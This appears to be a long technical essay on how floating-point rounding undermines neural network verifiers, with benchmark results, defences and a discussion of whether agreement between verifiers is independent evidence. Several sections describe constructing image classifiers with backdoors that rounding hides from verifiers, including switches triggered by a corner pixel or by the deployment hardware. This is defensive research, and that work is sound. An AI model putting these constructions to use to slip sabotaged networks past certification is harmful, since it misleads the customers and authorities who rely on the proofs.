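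The guarantee disappears if the order is unknown or can vary. Szász and colleagues assume a machine that follows the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic, applies one rounding rule throughout and may add in any order. For every such rounding rule, they give numbers and an order for which the verifier's interval leaves out a value that the machine can produce. On a machine that always rounds up, for example, (2^53 + 1) + 1 gives 2^53 + 4, which is also outside the interval. CROWN's linear formulas do not prevent this, because the formula for a sum is the sum itself, which the verifier still has to evaluate in some order.

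To be safe with intervals alone, a verifier would have to find the orders of addition that give the lowest and highest results. There are 34,459,425 ways to add just ten numbers in pairs, and there is no obvious shortcut for finding the extremes. Adding the largest number first can lower the total by rounding away the small numbers one by one, but it can also raise it. With 2^53 and three copies of 1.25, adding the largest number first rounds each 1.25 up to 2 and gives 2^53 + 6, while adding the small numbers first gives 2^53 + 4.

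This is why Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is computationally harder than theoretical soundness. They conjecture that finding the extreme orders is NP-hard in general. Their evidence is an earlier proof that a similar problem, finding the order with the smallest worst-case error, is NP-hard when the numbers have mixed signs.

The difficulty applies only to the tightest possible bounds. A verifier can avoid the search by using a wider bound that holds for every order, provided that bound is still narrow enough to prove something. The proofs show that these methods carry no guarantee about deployed networks, but they use numbers such as 2^53 that a normally trained network is unlikely to contain. They don't measure how often ordinary verdicts are wrong.

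### What α,β-CROWN and PyRAT do about rounding

α,β-CROWN can compute in either 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, according to its entry in the report by Ladner and colleagues. In both cases, as Szász and colleagues found when they examined the tool, the auto_LiRPA library stores its coefficients as ordinary floating-point numbers and ignores rounding errors. If the exact lower limit of some quantity is −2^24 − 1, for example, single precision turns it into −2^24, which is too high. Szász and colleagues class the β-CROWN method as theoretically sound, and that is fair to the algorithm. The program that carries it out doesn't strictly guarantee even that.

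Running α,β-CROWN in double precision makes its rounding errors roughly 500 million times smaller, but doesn't change those of the deployed network, which may well run in single precision or lower.

PyRAT's developers have dealt with rounding more carefully. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a mode that bounds the exact result of each operation between two floating-point numbers. The mode works only on a CPU, and users can turn it off to save time. The tool's entry in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) includes the same CPU restriction. By 2025, the team's description, which Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, no longer included it. That description mentions "floating-point soundness" and "fast GPU computation" without explaining that the soundness doesn't extend to GPU computation.

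In 2026 PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics card and 32 virtual CPU cores, so the hardware doesn't settle which mode it used. Its 1,586 proofs on the regular track may not account for rounding. Tsao and Talbot explain in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a workshop paper from July 2026, that PyRAT's graphics version relies on PyTorch, which doesn't let a program choose the direction of rounding.

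Even on a CPU, PyRAT's claim is narrower than "floating-point soundness" suggests. The developers' paper claims theoretical soundness, meaning soundness with respect to real arithmetic. This covers rounding in the verifier but not in the network.

### Rounding outwards

PyRAT's method, outward rounding, is standard in other fields that need guaranteed numerical answers. It takes time, partly because the processor must keep switching between rounding down and rounding up. Tsao and Talbot ran PyRAT's sound mode on nine instances of the SAT ReLU benchmark, with the tool's attacks switched off and a limit of five minutes per instance, and it solved one. The GPU version, which lacks the guarantee, returned answers for three, but two were wrong.

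Tsao and Talbot built their own solver, JET, which rounds outwards on a graphics processor. It gave no wrong answers on the nine instances, but it settled only two, both by finding counterexamples. This is probably due less to outward rounding than to JET's use of plain intervals, which lose the dependence between units that CROWN's linear bounds preserve. A test this small can't show how a sound version of CROWN would perform on the same hardware.

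Another approach is mixed-integer programming, which describes each unstable ReLU with a variable that must be 0 or 1 and uses a solver to search the combinations. The tool FMIPVerify adds rounding error to this description, so its proofs also cover the floating-point network. Murray notes that its developers tested it on images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of those in Murray's experiments.

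The solver's own arithmetic also matters. Tsao and Talbot gave Gurobi a system of six trigonometric equations and compared its answer with small ranges that an interval solver had calculated to contain a true solution. Three of Gurobi's six values fell outside their ranges, by at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. This confirms that Gurobi's answers are approximate, but an error of that size on an unrelated problem is weak evidence that its verdicts on neural networks are wrong.

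### A margin that holds for every order

A verifier can also use ordinary floating-point arithmetic and then widen the result by an error margin. ERAN, a family of verifiers from ETH Zurich, does this at each operation, with a margin proportional to the size of the numbers involved. Szász and colleagues proved that this isn't always enough. For example, a machine that starts from 2^53 and adds nine 1s one at a time loses every 1 to rounding and outputs 2^53. A verifier that adds the 1s first gets a lower limit of about 2^53 + 8. Widening lowers that to only about 2^53 + 4, which is still above the machine's output.

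A classical formula from numerical analysis gives a margin that does cover every order. For a sum of n products, the total rounding error is at most

γₙ × (the sum of the products' absolute values), where γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1.

Here u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, 2^−24 in single precision and 2^−53 in double precision. When n × u is small, γₙ is close to n × u. In the example, n is 10, and the true sum and the sum of the absolute values are both 2^53 + 9. The margin is therefore just over 10, and the range, from about 2^53 − 1 to 2^53 + 19, includes the troublesome 2^53. The verifier doesn't have to search through different orders of addition. A small extra term covers products too close to zero to store accurately. The formula assumes that the machine rounds every operation to the nearest available number and that no result is too large to store.

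The formula is loose because it allows for every rounding error pushing in the same direction, which hardly ever happens. Yao and colleagues, including Huan Zhang, who leads the α,β-CROWN team, wanted to check whether a cloud provider had really run the model it promised. They calculated worst-case margins for individual operations in several large networks and measured how much the results actually differed across four types of graphics processor. For the transformers, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the margins. Yao and colleagues considered the margins too loose to carry through a deep network, so they applied them to only one operation at a time.

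### Lipschitz certificates adjusted for rounding

Murray does carry such margins through whole networks, using a simpler kind of proof than α,β-CROWN's. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a network's output can change. Let m(x) be the correct label's score minus a rival label's score at input x. If moving the input by up to ε changes this difference by at most L × ε, then m(x) > L × ε proves that the correct label still scores higher than the rival everywhere within that distance.

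A network in floating-point arithmetic has no useful constant of this kind, because rounding can move its output by a fixed step however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and allows for rounding separately. The new condition is

m̂(x) − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where m̂(x) is the lead that the deployed network actually computes at x. E₁ bounds the rounding error at x itself, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within distance ε. Murray calculates both layer by layer. Each layer can amplify the error it receives, and it adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers passing through it.

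The next table shows the certified accuracy that Murray's method and ERAN's GPU version give for five image classifiers running in single precision. The "adjusted" column uses measurements from an extra double-precision run to tighten the margins.

| Images | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, adjusted | ERAN, exact arithmetic | ERAN, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 90.46% |
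| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 0.00% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.00% |

The two tools prove slightly different properties, since ERAN's region is a box that fits inside Murray's ball, so the useful comparison is between the columns for the same tool. Allowing for rounding lowers the certified accuracy of Murray's method by about a percentage point or less on every network except CIFAR-10. ERAN keeps most of its certified accuracy on MNIST but loses nearly all of it on the other four networks. Murray also ran ERAN without accounting for some of the rounding, and its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still only 3.00%. ERAN adds a margin for rounding to every product in its analysis, and these margins compound through the network, while Murray's method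 makes a single correction to the final lead.

Murray's method also loses the most certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, where it falls to 16.96% without the double-precision measurements. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture and loses less than one point even without them, so network size doesn't explain the drop. Rounding error grows with the size of the whole input, while the allowance in the original proof grows with ε. The ratio of input size to ε is about 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for EMNIST.

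The adjusted check is fast, taking 5 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, but Murray tested it only on fully connected ReLU networks. The theory doesn't yet cover merged operations or other special features of graphics hardware. A proof assistant has checked the mathematics but not the Python program that applies it.

At 16-bit precision, neither tool certified a single image. CIFAR-10 images have n = 3,072 inputs and u is 2^−11, so n × u is 1.5, which makes the allowance for error larger than the sum it is supposed to bound. Hardware makers are moving towards 16-bit and even 8-bit formats, where these guarantees would be most useful.

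### Verifying the network's actual code

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. Software verifiers, which engineers already use on device drivers and other C programs, model floating-point operations exactly as the code performs them. The code also fixes the order of the additions, as long as the compiler preserves it, and Szász and colleagues' positive result applies when that order is fixed.

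Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that rounding can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. Their example is SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), a substitute for the sigmoid that takes less compute. In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x increases, but in single precision it sometimes does. At x = 15 it gives exactly 0.9375, but at the slightly larger x = 15 + 3 × 2^−20 it gives about 0.93749994.

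This happens because the gap between single-precision numbers doubles at 16, from 2^−20 just below it to 2^−19 just above. Adding 1 to the second input should give 16 + 3 × 2^−20, but single precision can't represent that number, so the machine rounds it up to 16 + 4 × 2^−20. The denominator has then grown by a larger proportion than the numerator, so the result falls. A verifier that bounds SoftSign by calculating its values at the two ends of an interval relies on the result never falling as the input increases.

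Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 small C programs with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs, the wrong answer for 3% and no answer for the rest. CBMC gave the most right answers, 371, but also gave 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 right answers and no wrong ones.

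Of the 225 wrong verdicts, 215 were false alarms, so the errors are less worrying than the total suggests. The other ten were false proofs, all from one tool, PeSCo, on networks built from logic formulas.

Scale is the greater obstacle. The average tool solved 42% of the problems about single layers, but fewer than 10% of the problems in each group about whole networks. The benchmark's 331 problems from VNN-COMP involve networks with only a few hundred units, yet CBMC solved 80 of them and the other seven tools solved none.

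Software verifiers also have bugs. Many of ESBMC's verdicts from 2022 and 2023 were false proofs. Its developers traced them to a mistake in one of its algorithms, which they found only after Manino's group released an earlier version of the benchmark. The number of wrong verdicts then fell from 295 to zero. (The paper's authors all work on ESBMC, but they tested it without modifying it.) Verifying the network's code instead of the network removes the mismatch in arithmetic, but the proof still depends on the verifier being correct.

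Szász and colleagues point to another option, changing the deployed network's arithmetic. Fixed-point arithmetic stores numbers as whole multiples of a fixed step, so the order of addition doesn't affect a sum unless a result is too large to store. The rounding error in the remaining operations has a known limit. Engineers would have to convert the network and then verify the converted version.

### When rounding is too small to matter

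For a normally trained network in single precision, rounding errors are often tiny compared with the margin by which a property holds. Consider a unit that adds 512 products whose absolute values total 100. By the formula above, its rounding error is at most about 0.003. If the correct label's score leads by 0.5 throughout the region, and later layers don't greatly amplify the error, rounding can't change the label.

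Murray checked this on three normally trained image classifiers. For each test image that a verifier had certified in exact arithmetic, an attack searched the permitted region for another image that the single-precision network labels differently. The attack found none, though it could have missed some, and the result is consistent with how small the rounding errors are. Manino and colleagues got a similar result when they translated competition benchmarks into C. For 206 of 208 properties with known counterexamples, at least one of those counterexamples still violated the property when run through the C program.

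The reply holds only if the numbers inside the network are moderate. If the absolute values of the 512 products total 10 million but the products cancel to leave a result near 1, the formula allows an error of about 300. Training rarely produces such cancellation, but anyone who controls the weights can add it without much effect on the network's accuracy, and researchers have used this in experiments to obtain false proofs. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish a network with this cancellation from one without it.

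Whether a proof survives rounding also depends on its margin. Murray's Lipschitz method overestimates how sensitive a network is, so most of its certificates have margin to spare. α,β-CROWN, which uses branch and bound, discards a part of the region as soon as the lower bound there is above zero, however slightly, and a complete verifier will eventually prove even properties that hold by a tiny margin. The user can't tell from an "unsat" result whether the margin was 0.5 or 0.0000001.

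A user can allow for rounding error by checking a slightly stronger property, such as f(x) ≥ 0.01 instead of f(x) ≥ 0, which changes the threshold in the specification but not the verifier. If the verifier's and the network's rounding errors add up to less than 0.01, the proof also holds for the deployed network. Showing this requires a calculation like Murray's that covers every input in the region, and for most of the networks that α,β-CROWN verifies, nobody has published one.

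## Experiments in which rounding produced false proofs

Rounding can produce a false proof by accident, when an untampered network appears to satisfy a property by a margin smaller than the rounding error. Somebody can also cause one deliberately by choosing weights that make the errors large. An engineer who verifies a network trained in-house mainly has to worry about accidents, while a customer who receives a network from a supplier has to consider both. Researchers have produced both kinds of false proof, but finding the accidental ones took a much more careful search.

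### Ordinary networks, carefully chosen images

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for accidental false proofs from MIPVerify, a complete verifier that encodes the network as a mixed-integer program and passes it to a solver such as Gurobi. They trained two small convolutional networks, one on MNIST's handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10 photographs. The networks were provably robust on 94.63% of the digits at ε = 0.1 and 44.73% of the photographs at ε = 2/255.

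On most test images the correct label leads by far more than any rounding error. Jia and Rinard therefore created images with almost no lead, in three steps:

1. They darkened a certified test image until MIPVerify only just certified it. Ideally, making it darker by another ten-millionth of the original brightness would have lost the certificate.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the image in the surrounding box on which the correct label's lead was smallest.
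3. They changed that image's pixels at random by up to 0.0000002 at a time, without leaving the box, and kept each change that reduced the lead computed by the running network. If the lead fell below zero, the network had mislabelled an image in a certified box.

The last step works because even such tiny changes to the input alter the rounding errors, and the output can change by much more than the input did.

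Jia and Rinard did this for 32 images from each dataset. They ran the networks with five PyTorch implementations of convolution, which would all give the same result in exact arithmetic but organise the calculation differently. The table shows how many of the 32 certificates they refuted in each case.

| Implementation of convolution | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
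| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

In total, 320 attempts produced 82 refutations. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but makes larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of them. Whether a certificate held could therefore depend on a choice of library routine that the specification doesn't mention.

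Jia and Rinard had pushed every image to the edge of what MIPVerify would certify, so the figure of a quarter does not measure how often its ordinary verdicts are wrong. The error rate at the edge may be higher than a quarter, because many attempts failed when the verifier timed out before the search got close enough. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the lead started below 0.00000083, and in 18 of those the network mislabelled the image before any random changes.

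Plain CROWN produced no false proofs on the same images. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the darkened ones, since its bounds were too loose to prove a property with so little margin. α,β-CROWN probably lacks this protection because it uses branch and bound to tighten loose bounds, but Jia and Rinard did not test it.

Murray found that loose bounds are not enough to protect a Lipschitz certifier from rounding errors, even when the certifier computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. On three normally trained image classifiers running in single precision, a search found false certificates at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. These counterexamples were of no practical interest, since the usual radii for these networks are 0.141 to 0.3. When the same networks ran in 16-bit precision, the radii of the false certificates were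 several thousand times larger, between 0.0004 and 0.009, and so closer to the usual range.

### α,β-CROWN with its attack switched off

The most direct evidence about α,β-CROWN comes from Tsao and Talbot, who ran nine SAT ReLU problems with every tool's attack switched off, so that verdicts had to come from the bounds and the search. With its default branch and bound, α,β-CROWN reported "unsat" on two problems for which other tools found counterexamples. It reported "unsat" for one of them on both a CPU and a graphics processor, and for the other on the CPU but "unknown" on the graphics processor. It solved none of the other seven.

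α,β-CROWN, the field's leading verifier, produced these false proofs on networks that nobody designed to exploit rounding. In the competition, it gives the right verdict on all 100 SAT ReLU problems, but there it uses an attack and a mixed-integer solver.

Tsao and Talbot blame rounding, which is plausible. At a satisfying assignment the first output is exactly 1, the smallest value that counts as a violation, so a verifier that computed an upper bound of 0.9999999 would discard the solution. The different verdicts on the two processors also suggest that arithmetic is the cause.

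But they did not isolate the cause. A program that treated "at least 1" as "more than 1" would make the same mistake without any rounding, and so might one with an ordinary bug in its bounds. Two checks would help:

- Loosen the output conditions by a thousandth and run the problems again. If α,β-CROWN still reports "unsat", the error is far too large to be rounding in such a small network.
- Print the bound that led to the verdict. A value of exactly 1 would point to the handling of ties, and a value just below 1 to rounding.

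False proofs now seem at least as likely as faulty counterexamples to explain SuperSimple's 14 penalties on this benchmark in 2026, because SuperSimple relies on the same auto_LiRPA bounds. Before this result, faulty counterexamples seemed more likely.

### Networks designed to mislead

Someone who controls the weights doesn't have to search for a near-tie. Jia and Rinard showed this with a small network designed to fool CROWN. Verifiers often merge consecutive layers whose units are always active, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but changes the rounding. They set up one unit so that, in CROWN's calculation, it reached its activation threshold but never crossed it. CROWN certified the network, but when the network ran, rounding could activate the unit and change the label. They found inputs for which this happened for all five implementations of convolution. They also point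 out that a supplier could rescale the outputs so that the scores look normal.

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a more powerful construction. One unit in the network adds a small number and two very large numbers that cancel, so the sum should be the small number. The deployed network adds them in an order that preserves the small number. MIPVerify's solver can add them in an order that loses it to rounding, and the solver then analyses a network in which that unit is always off.

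Zombori and colleagues tested 500 variants of this network at each of 17 sizes of the large numbers, with three different solvers. Every variant had an adversarial example, but MIPVerify always reported that none existed. The huge weights would look suspicious to anyone who inspected the file, so the researchers also made versions without extreme weights. These also produced false proofs every time at all but the smallest size, where between 92% and 99% of them did so with all three solvers.

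They then used the device as a switch for a backdoor in an MNIST classifier. If one corner pixel is brighter than a small threshold, the network changes its answer to the next digit. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so the test accuracy stayed at 98.11%. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test images were misclassified or open to attack at ε = 0.1, the same as for the original network. The correct figure was 100%, because brightening the pixel by little more than 0.05 always triggered the backdoor.

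Zombori and colleagues also ran quick, untuned tests on four other verifiers.

| Verifier | Simple network | Classifier with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | Correct verdict | Could not process it |
| Neurify | False proof for large regions | False proofs for all 1,000 images |
| nnenum | False proof after a small change to the network | False proofs for 180 of 980 images, the rest undecided |
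| RefinePoly | Could not process it | False proofs for 33 of 980 images, the rest undecided |

Neurify's result may be due to a bug, since infinite and undefined values appeared among its bounds. RefinePoly's 33 false proofs are more instructive because the tool combines DeepPoly, a method from the ERAN family that allows for rounding, with a mixed-integer solver. Allowing for rounding in one component evidently does not protect the whole tool, although Zombori and colleagues warn that they could not exactly reproduce RefinePoly's published results either.

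An ordinary attack would often have exposed this backdoor. One standard attack found adversarial examples created by the backdoor for more than 30% of the images, and another did so for more than 90%. A tool such as α,β-CROWN, which tries attacks before attempting a proof, would therefore have had a good chance of reporting "sat". But when Zombori and colleagues made the trigger depend on a pattern of several pixels, the success rate of both attacks fell below 3%, the same level as on the original network.

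### An exact verifier can also be misled

MIPVerify's mistake came from arithmetic inside the solver, but Murray's experiments with altered weights show that exact arithmetic in the verifier is not a complete solution. Murray added large constants inside each of the three classifiers and had the next layer subtract them again. The constants almost completely cancel in exact arithmetic, so the exact certifier's results hardly change. But when the network runs, adding and subtracting them leaves rounding errors about a million times larger than before.

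The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of those (0.25%), a search found another image within the standard radius that the network labelled differently. The search also refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) on Fashion MNIST and 370 (7.9%) on CIFAR-10. It can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers of false certificates may be higher.

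These percentages are much lower than Zombori and colleagues' 100% because the altered weights add noise to the outputs rather than switching between two chosen behaviours. A supplier could use such a network to obtain some false certificates, but couldn't easily choose how the network behaves when a certificate fails.

### Triggers in the hardware

Szász and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the MIPVerify backdoor, built networks with a backdoor triggered by the deployment environment instead of the input. The networks contain a sum whose value depends on the precision or the order of addition, and that value determines whether the backdoor is active. A network can therefore behave normally in one environment and differently in another, even for the same image. They report that all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to such attacks.

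α,β-CROWN has no protection against such a switch in principle. Murray lists it with Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV as tools that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

Testing is also less useful here than against a backdoor triggered by a pixel. Someone could test every image in the box on the developer's machine and find nothing, because the altered behaviour doesn't occur there. The customer would have to repeat the tests on the hardware that will run the network, with the same libraries, precision and batch size.

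This attack requires a supplier who knows or can guess the deployment environment and has a reason to choose this method over simpler kinds of sabotage. The threat is most realistic where a certificate decides whether a network may be sold or installed, since the supplier then gains directly from a false proof.

### Responses and defences

Some developers knew about the risk before these attacks and accepted it. Zombori and colleagues note that the Reluplex paper discusses rounding but recommends floating-point arithmetic for efficiency, and that nnenum's developers deliberately made the same tradeoff.

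Zombori and colleagues propose a simple defence, which is to change every weight at random by up to about one part in a billion before verification. This has little effect on a normal network. Even changes of one part in a million did not alter the original classifier's accuracy or any of its verification results. The backdoor, however, depends on two huge numbers cancelling exactly, and after the change they no longer do. About half the time this turns the switch off permanently, which removes the backdoor. The rest of the time the switch still works but no longer depends on rounding, so the verifier can detect it.

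In tests where the switch still worked, MIPVerify then found the backdoor for 98.3% of the images. With larger changes to the weights, this fell to 91.03% at one part in a million and 75.85% at one part in a thousand. Zombori and colleagues suggest that the authority could approve the altered copy instead of the original, so that a backdoor disabled by the noise stays disabled in the network people use.

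The defence targets one attack, and its inventors expect other attacks to get past it. It may do little against Murray's altered networks, because slightly changing the weights should not reduce the large constants or the rounding errors they cause.

Murray's own method, which accounts for rounding, rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. It certified nothing on the deliberately altered networks. This is the right way for a verifier to fail, because a customer would know that something about the network prevents a guarantee.

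A slide presentation from the car-parts manufacturer Continental (2026) announces two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, for triggers that depend on the order of addition, and describes an algorithm that handles the effect of reordering floating-point operations. In February 2026 the paper on these tools was still listed as upcoming work, and the slides give no figures for their speed or the size of network they can handle.

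### How often rounding changes an ordinary verdict

None of these experiments measured how many proofs on ordinary benchmarks are false because of rounding. Jia and Rinard selected near-ties, the SAT ReLU problems have no margin by construction, and Murray's reassuring result on test images is for a method that leaves far more slack than α,β-CROWN does. Manino and colleagues checked whether known counterexamples survive in floating-point code, which tests "sat" verdicts, not proofs. Jia and Rinard mention that other researchers had seen Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally give wrong results on large benchmarks, but they don't say how many of those errors came from rounding.

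A rough calculation suggests that rounding produces few false proofs for image classifiers. The largest starting lead that Jia and Rinard's search overcame was 0.00032. If the correct label's smallest lead in the box is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across all certified images, about 8 of the 25,257 proofs behind the six certified accuracies in Kaulen's benchmark would have a lead below 0.00032. Even if all eight were false, no published accuracy would change by as much as 0.1 percentage points.

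The even spread is a guess, and Kaulen's networks are larger than Jia and Rinard's, so their rounding errors may be larger too. The estimate is also no use where small margins are common. Competition benchmarks often favour hard instances, which tend to be close to the boundary between true and false. A single false proof matters more for a controller than in an average over 10,000 photographs, because the controller's proof is supposed to cover every state in a region.

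The α,β-CROWN team could get a better figure by rerunning its 1,982 competition proofs with a small safety margin, for example a required lead of 0.001. The proofs that failed would form a short list of verdicts to check with more careful arithmetic. They would not necessarily be false, since some would fail by timing out.

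## What agreement between different verifiers shows

An engineer who doubts an unsat verdict can give the same problem to a second verifier. If the second verifier agrees, the verdict is more credible, but how much more depends on how likely both tools are to be wrong on the same problem. Computer scientists faced this question in the late 1970s, when some proposed N-version programming, which runs several separately written programs in parallel and uses the majority's answer. The method relied on the programs failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

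### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. After a short acceptance test, Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs. Each program produced 241 results per input, and they compared all of these with the results of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

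The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. This actually happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

Some pairs of programs shared far more of their failures than others, and a less reliable program can be a better check than a more reliable one if it makes different mistakes. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times. Program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those inputs, so checking program 8 against it would have caught none of program 8's errors. Program 22 was the least reliable, with 9,656 failures, but it shared only 36 of them with program 8 and would have caught 89% of that program's errors.

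Some of the shared mistakes involved geometry. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Most neural network verifiers similarly assume that the networks they analyse use exact arithmetic.

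### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment was too small and the programming too casual. Avizienis (1990) describes a stricter process in *Software Fault Tolerance*. It sets explicit requirements for diversity, rules that isolate the teams and protocols for communicating with them. In a UCLA study with six programs in six languages, developers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair was identical.

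*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) argues that the number of identical faults does not measure how often programs fail together. Some of Knight and Leveson's own programs had failed on the same inputs because of faults in unrelated parts of the code. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently, and one of the critics, John Kelly, had helped analyze the results.

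The report on that experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains why engineers had hoped for more from redundant software. Duplicating hardware works well because physical parts wear out independently, but a design fault is present from the start, and two designs may both fail on the same input.

I find the reply convincing on independence, but it doesn't show that a second program is useless, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that. Their average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, while the average group of three programs, using a majority vote, failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the group's failure rate would have been about 0.0001%.

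In the UCLA study, testing after acceptance also found five more faults, two of them identical. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that as software matures, debugging removes each programmer's own mistakes and leaves the ones that everybody makes.

### The arithmetic of a second verdict

Nobody knows how often verifiers report false proofs, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose each of two tools gives a false proof in one case in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in

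0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one case in a million. Now suppose a tenth of each tool's errors have a cause that affects both tools. Such a common-cause failure occurs in one case in 10,000, and the remaining errors coincide so rarely that they hardly change the total. The chance of a joint error is therefore about 100 times higher than under independence.

At these rates, one tool would produce about 25 false proofs among the 25,257 behind the six certified accuracies in Kaulen's benchmark. If a second tool confirmed every proof, the expected number of false proofs left would be 0.025 if the tools' errors were independent and about 2.5 if they had the shared cause. Improving the parts the tools don't share would barely reduce the 2.5.

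One of Avizienis's students objected that a majority vote gives a wrong answer only if the programs make the same error, since otherwise their outputs differ. This doesn't hold for verifiers, because they have very few possible answers. Two verifiers that wrongly report a proof give the same output even if their errors are different.

Testing can't settle how independent two verifiers are, at least at low error rates. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the failure rates required of life-critical software. Even the modest rate in the illustration would be hard to confirm. To be 95% confident that two tools both give a false proof on fewer than one in 10,000 false properties, a tester would need to run them on about 30,000 such properties without a joint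 error, and the original SoundnessBench had only 206.

Different verifiers have agreed on false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both gave false proofs because of the average-pooling bug in their shared library. MIPVerify and Neurify are separate programs, but both gave false proofs about the classifier with the hidden backdoor, though Neurify's error may simply have been a bug.

### What the tools have in common

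The table below is based on the teams' own descriptions, which Ladner and colleagues and Kaulen and colleagues reproduce. A zonotope is a shape made from a centre and a set of directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. A star set adds linear conditions on those numbers, so finding its limits usually requires a linear programming solver.

| Tool | Main method | Code for the bounds | Outside solver | Processor |
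|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | auto_LiRPA, in PyTorch | Gurobi on some benchmarks | CPU and GPU |
| NeuralSAT | Logical search with linear bounds | auto_LiRPA | Gurobi | GPU |
| Bright | Linear bounds, branch and bound | Own, in JAX | Gurobi | CPU and GPU |
| Vibecheck | Linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets and others | Own, written with an AI assistant | Gurobi | GPU |
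| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | Own, closed source | None listed | CPU and GPU |
| CORA | Zonotopes with splitting | Own, in MATLAB | None listed | GPU |
| NNV | Star sets | Own, in MATLAB | None listed | CPU for proofs |
| n2v | Star sets, zonotopes | Own, in Python | HiGHS | CPU and GPU |
| nnenum | Star sets | Own, in Python | GLPK, or Gurobi | CPU |

Two verifiers can be independent in one part and identical in another. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer describe how NeuralSAT uses DPLL(T), a method from logic solvers. It treats "this ReLU is active" as a true-or-false statement, tries combinations of such statements, and uses bounds to rule out impossible ones. When a combination fails, the tool records a rule that stops it from trying the same conflict again. Because NeuralSAT shares its bounding method with α,β-CROWN, agreement between them is almost no evidence that the bounds are correct.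 It is useful evidence that they keep track of splits correctly, which SoundnessBench tested poorly.

Bright computes its bounds with its own code, so a bug in auto_LiRPA would not affect it. But it follows the published α-CROWN and β-CROWN methods. It can also pass cases to Gurobi, so an error in Gurobi could cause wrong results in both Bright and α,β-CROWN.

CORA, or nnenum with GLPK, is a better check on α,β-CROWN, because either differs from it in method, code and solver. n2v with HiGHS is another good choice. But a fourth or fifth verifier adds less evidence than it would if the tools were all independent. The same team at Vanderbilt develops NNV and n2v, nnenum relies on star sets as they do, and the two people behind Vibecheck also work on nnenum.

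The user also has to check that an unsat verdict from NNV or n2v came from star sets or another sound method before counting it as confirmation. Both tools include conformal prediction, a statistical method that scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

When each team wrote its own VNN-LIB parser, agreement between two tools was some evidence that both had parsed the specification correctly. That evidence will be weaker for tools that adopt the shared parsers for version 2.0, because an error in a shared parser would affect every tool that uses it. I think the shared parsers are still worthwhile, because they should prevent many misreadings and ordinary benchmarks expose parsing errors well.

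None of these pairings accounts for rounding in the deployed network. The software verifiers that Manino and colleagues tested on C code would be a much more independent check, but they can rarely verify whole networks.

A newer program, alabsystems' *ny*, differs from α,β-CROWN in nearly every column of the table. It is written in Rust, uses only its own solver to reach verdicts, and calculates bounds on its rounding errors. Its developers describe it as pre-1.0 research software, and it did not take part in the 2026 competition, so its verdicts have little public track record.

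### A second verifier in two months

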